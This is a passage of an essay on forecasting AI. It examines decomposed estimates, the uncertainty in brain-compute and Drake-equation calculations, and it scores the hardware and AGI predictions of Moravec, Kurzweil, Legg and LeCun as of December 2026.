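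Splitting estimates into parts helped with five of the six very large numbers. It made estimates of the circulation of *TV Guide* worse, because people could not estimate the parts any better than the whole. The worst case was the number of Argentines who move to the United States each year, where the error grew from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47. The estimates of each part varied as much as the direct guesses, and the errors were not independent. One part was the US population, which the typical participant got wrong by a factor of two.

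Splitting a problem did little to correct overconfidence. People who guessed directly expected 39 percent of their answers to be within 10 percent of the truth, but 11 percent were. Those who split the problem expected 33 percent, but 9 percent were.

Very large numbers are also hard to check. The 1975 paper mistakenly gave the number of cards sent to a Philadelphia radio station as 66.5 billion instead of 66.5 million. That would have been about 300 cards for every American, yet other papers repeated the figure without question.

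By these standards, the computing power of a brain is a good candidate for splitting into parts, since the number is very large and nobody has a reliable intuition for it. But only some of the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. The FLOP needed per spike is nearly as uncertain as the final answer, and so is the horizon in Bio Anchors.

Cotra's six weighted anchors each estimate the whole requirement under a different assumption, so the experiments with multiplied parts do not show whether her method improves accuracy. *Choosing the number of conditioning events in judgemental forecasting* (1997) studies how many such assumptions a forecaster should use.

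### Single values and full ranges

Even well-chosen parts can mislead if each enters the calculation as a single number. Sandberg and colleagues showed this in their toy calculation, which used nine invented factors. Their main analysis applies the same treatment to the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to estimate the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy. Published estimates range from 0.0003 to 100 million.

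Sandberg and colleagues replaced the single values with ranges that reflect current scientific knowledge. The average answer was 27 million civilisations because a few enormous results pulled it up. The median was only 0.32, and there was a 52 percent chance that the answer was below one. Someone who quoted only the average would expect a crowded galaxy, although an empty one is about as likely.

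Most of this comes from one factor, the chance that life begins on a suitable planet, for which they allowed an uncertainty of about 200 orders of magnitude. When they set every other factor to the most optimistic published value, the chance of an answer below one was still 41 percent. Because they had chosen that range themselves, they also drew each factor at random from values other scientists had published, and the chance was still 30 percent.

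Brain estimates behave in the same way. Carlsmith's best guess for the computing power that would match a brain is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, and his inputs gave a typical error of about 1.2 orders of magnitude. If the error follows a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, a computer that performs 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, ten times the best guess, still has a 20 percent chance of being too slow, and the average requirement is about 50 times the best guess.

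### Dates drawn from brain hardware

For 50 years, writers have estimated the brain's computing power, calculated when computers would reach it, and used that date to predict human-level AI. Such a prediction combines a forecast of the price of computing with a forecast of what people will achieve with it, and the two need to be scored separately.

In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), Moravec calculated that the computers typically used in AI research were 100,000 to a million times too slow to match human vision and similar abilities. He thought engineers could close the gap in ten years and that human equivalence might follow in the 1980s. According to his *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), he then put the brain at 10¹² operations per second. While preparing his 1988 book *Mind Children*, he raised this to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it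 by about 2020 or 2030. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he raised the estimate again, to 10¹⁴, and expected a $1,000 machine to reach it in the 2020s.

His estimate for the brain grew 100-fold, and his forecast date moved back by about 40 years. If computers double in speed every 18 months, a 100-fold increase takes only ten years, so most of the delay had other causes. The early date depended on a research effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, which never happened, and the computers available to AI researchers stayed at about a million operations per second until around 1990.

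The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, meaning that a judge could not tell it from a person in conversation. In the same book, he estimated that the brain performs 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second and expected a $1,000 computer to match it by about 2020. He repeated the 2029 prediction in 2005, as he recalls in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Ray Kurzweil*.

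Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, estimated as early as 2009 that "minimal AGI" (artificial general intelligence) had an even chance of arriving by 2028, according to Frontier Voices' *Shane Legg*. By this he means an AI that no longer fails at mental tasks in ways that would be surprising in a person. In 2011, he gave human-level AI a 10 percent chance by 2018, 50 percent by 2028 and 90 percent by 2050. He still expected AGI around 2028 when he recorded the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Shane Legg (DeepMind Founder)* in 2023, and in December 2025 he thought it was probably about two years away.

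The table scores these forecasts as of December 2026, counting one FLOP as one operation.

| Forecast | Hardware | Result | AI | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1978 | Gap of up to a million closed in ten years | Missed | Human equivalence, perhaps in the 1980s | Missed |
| Moravec, 1988 | 10¹³ operations per second for $10,000 by 2020 or 2030 | Met by 2020, with a factor of ten to spare | Human-level robots at about the same time | Not yet, open until 2030 |
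| Moravec, 1998 | 10¹⁴ for $1,000 in the 2020s | Roughly met | Humanlike robots possible before 2050 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 and 2005 | 2 × 10¹⁶ for $1,000 by about 2020 | Missed, still about 200 times too slow | Turing test by 2029 | Open, though models already pass short versions |
| Legg, 2009 to 2011 | No figure in his 2011 forecast | | Even chance of human-level AI by 2028 | Open |

The result for Moravec's 1998 forecast is based on gaming cards. The fastest of these perform roughly 10¹⁴ FLOP/s and cost from $1,000 to a few thousand dollars. Kurzweil's shortfall is smaller if one also counts the cards' low-precision arithmetic.

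Moravec was more accurate about the price of computing than about the hardware that would provide it. He suggested that components based on quantum effects might replace conventional transistors, but the cheap computing power came from graphics chips made of ordinary transistors. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) has similarly remarked that it is probably easier to predict how much computation a dollar will buy in 20 years than which computing architecture will supply it.

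His forecasts about AI depended on the premise that AI improves as researchers get faster computers. He supported this premise with examples from robot vision. A million instructions per second were enough to follow a white line, 100 million to follow a road, and 10 billion to find objects in a cluttered bin. These examples were a reasonable test of the premise for vision, but the last one used only one ten-thousandth of the computing power he estimated for the brain.

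By 2004, a cluster of 1,100 Macintosh computers that cost about $6 million could perform over 10¹³ operations per second, Moravec's 1988 figure for a whole brain. It did not lead to human-level AI. Moravec had expected owners of such expensive machines to use them for physics instead. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), the economist Robin Hanson asked whether progress depends on the typical researcher's computer. If it did, he pointed out, giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing the others would greatly speed up progress. He also raised the alternative that progress depends on the most powerful computer available to any researcher. Companies have since put enormous computing power into a few training runs, which produced much of the progress of the 2020s.

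Moravec also foresaw that large computers would train programs and copy the results into many robots. He thought the training computers might be 1,000 times as powerful as a robot's computer. Training DeepSeek's larger model in 90 days takes about 1.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which is 13,000 times his figure for a robot's brain.

AI has developed in a different order from the one Moravec expected. He believed that most human intelligence is unconscious, and he proposed building robots in stages that repeat the evolution of the brain. By late 2026, AI systems had solved famous open problems in mathematics, but in June of that year Patel wrote that robots still could not do complex, open-ended work. Human-level AI may yet arrive in the decade Moravec named in 1998, but this would only weakly support his reasoning, because the path there was so different.

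### Which forecasts people remember

Between the 1970s and 2004, Moravec gave at least four different forecast dates, including the 1980s and the 2020s. It is easy to quote the forecast for the 2020s and leave out the one for the 1980s, but a fair assessment of his record must include all of them, even if the last proves right.

When many people make forecasts, one of them may also be right by chance. Suppose 20 people each pick a decade at random from the next ten. The chance that at least one of them picks the right decade is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88 percent, and that person may later seem to have had unusual insight. Destinyland's *When Will AI Surpass Human Intelligence?* describes 21 AI experts who gave dates for several milestones in 2010. Seven expected AI to produce work worthy of a Nobel Prize within 20 years. If this happens by 2030, people will probably quote those seven more often than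 the other 14.

Kurzweil supports his date by citing his own record. According to TWiT's *Beyond AGI*, he counts 86 percent of his 147 predictions for 2009 as correct to within a year. He scored them himself, and success with ten-year predictions is weak evidence about a different kind of prediction made 30 years ahead. According to the same page, experts at a Stanford conference in 2000 predicted that human-level AI was 100 years away. Their forecast now looks much worse than his, though his has not yet come true.

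There are also fewer independent forecasts than forecasters. Legg has said that he formed his view around 2001, after reading Kurzweil's book. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) also started from estimates of the brain's processing power and the growth of computer hardware, and argued for expecting superhuman AI by about 2033. If AI reaches human level around 2030, all of these writers will look right, but largely because they relied on the same trend.

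### Predictions drawn from the data gap

Predictions about what models cannot do are easier to score, because one counterexample refutes them. In a January 2022 interview, LeCun said that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, so even a "GPT-5000" trained on text would never learn this. Chat models answered such questions correctly within about a year. Either text contains this knowledge or models can work it out from related passages. The prediction rested on LeCun's premise about what text contains, so its failure weakens his argument more than any correction to his byte counts would.

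As late as 2025, some sceptics who began with the data gap argued that language models had not produced a single correct new idea in any science, and that more scaling would probably not change this. Models soon produced new results in mathematics by solving famous open problems. They also improved on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. The best score rose from 2 percent in late 2024 to 41 percent a year later, according to Epoch AI, and by the autumn of 2026 models could solve nearly all of the hardest tier, though such scores might reflect skill with known techniques.

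Models have improved similarly at programming. On SWE-bench Verified, which consists of small repairs to real programs, the best score rose from 55 to 81 percent over the same year. By late 2026, models often finished software tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. This supports Patel's premise that companies can train models on common tasks, at least in programming.

Robotics has so far gone as the sceptics expected, despite the millions of hours of demonstrations that Patel mentions. A likely reason it differs from mathematics and programming is that a computer can easily create new training examples by checking a proof or running a program, whereas a robot has to try things in the real world or in an imperfect simulation. The data gap seems to limit AI mainly where new data is hard to produce, which can't be seen from a single ratio for all skills.

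These results leave LeCun's broader claim that text alone cannot produce human-level AI untested, because frontier models now also learn from images and from their own attempts at tasks.

### Criteria for using a comparison

Five criteria help to decide how much weight a comparison deserves in a forecast.

- **Both sides use the same unit.** The comparison of energy use that set a training total against a brain's daily consumption fails here.

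- **The inputs have published ranges.** Carlsmith gives a low and a high value for each input, so readers can see which one matters most. LeCun used single values and later changed them. His ratio fell by a factor of 45 while his conclusion stayed the same, which suggests that the conclusion never depended on the ratio.

- **Someone has tested the bridging premise.** Training runs have tested the idea that a model needs as much computation as a brain performs in a lifetime, and it failed. Bio Anchors also relies on the premise that human technology lags behind nature by a similar factor in different fields. A commenter under *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* suggests fixing the measures in advance, comparing many more technologies, and repeating the comparison for 1950 and 2000 to see whether the factor stays constant.

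- **Independent methods agree.** Moravec supported his estimate of the brain with the chess computer Deep Blue, which had a thirtieth of the computing power he gave the brain and played about as well as Garry Kasparov. The two agree only if Kasparov could use a thirtieth of his brain's power for chess. Moravec called this plausible but had no measurement, so almost any estimate could have passed the test with a different fraction.

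- **The forecast can fail, and rival views disagree about it.** AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* predicted that matching the brain's communication speed would cost less than $100 an hour within seven to fourteen years, which people can check by 2029. But such a success would support only a hardware forecast. In the survey that Epoch AI analysed, 421 people predicted AI results for 2025. Their median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 percent, almost exactly right. Yet those who expected AI to surpass human workers by 2030 did about as well overall as those who expected it later, so a year of accurate forecasts gave little reason to prefer either view.
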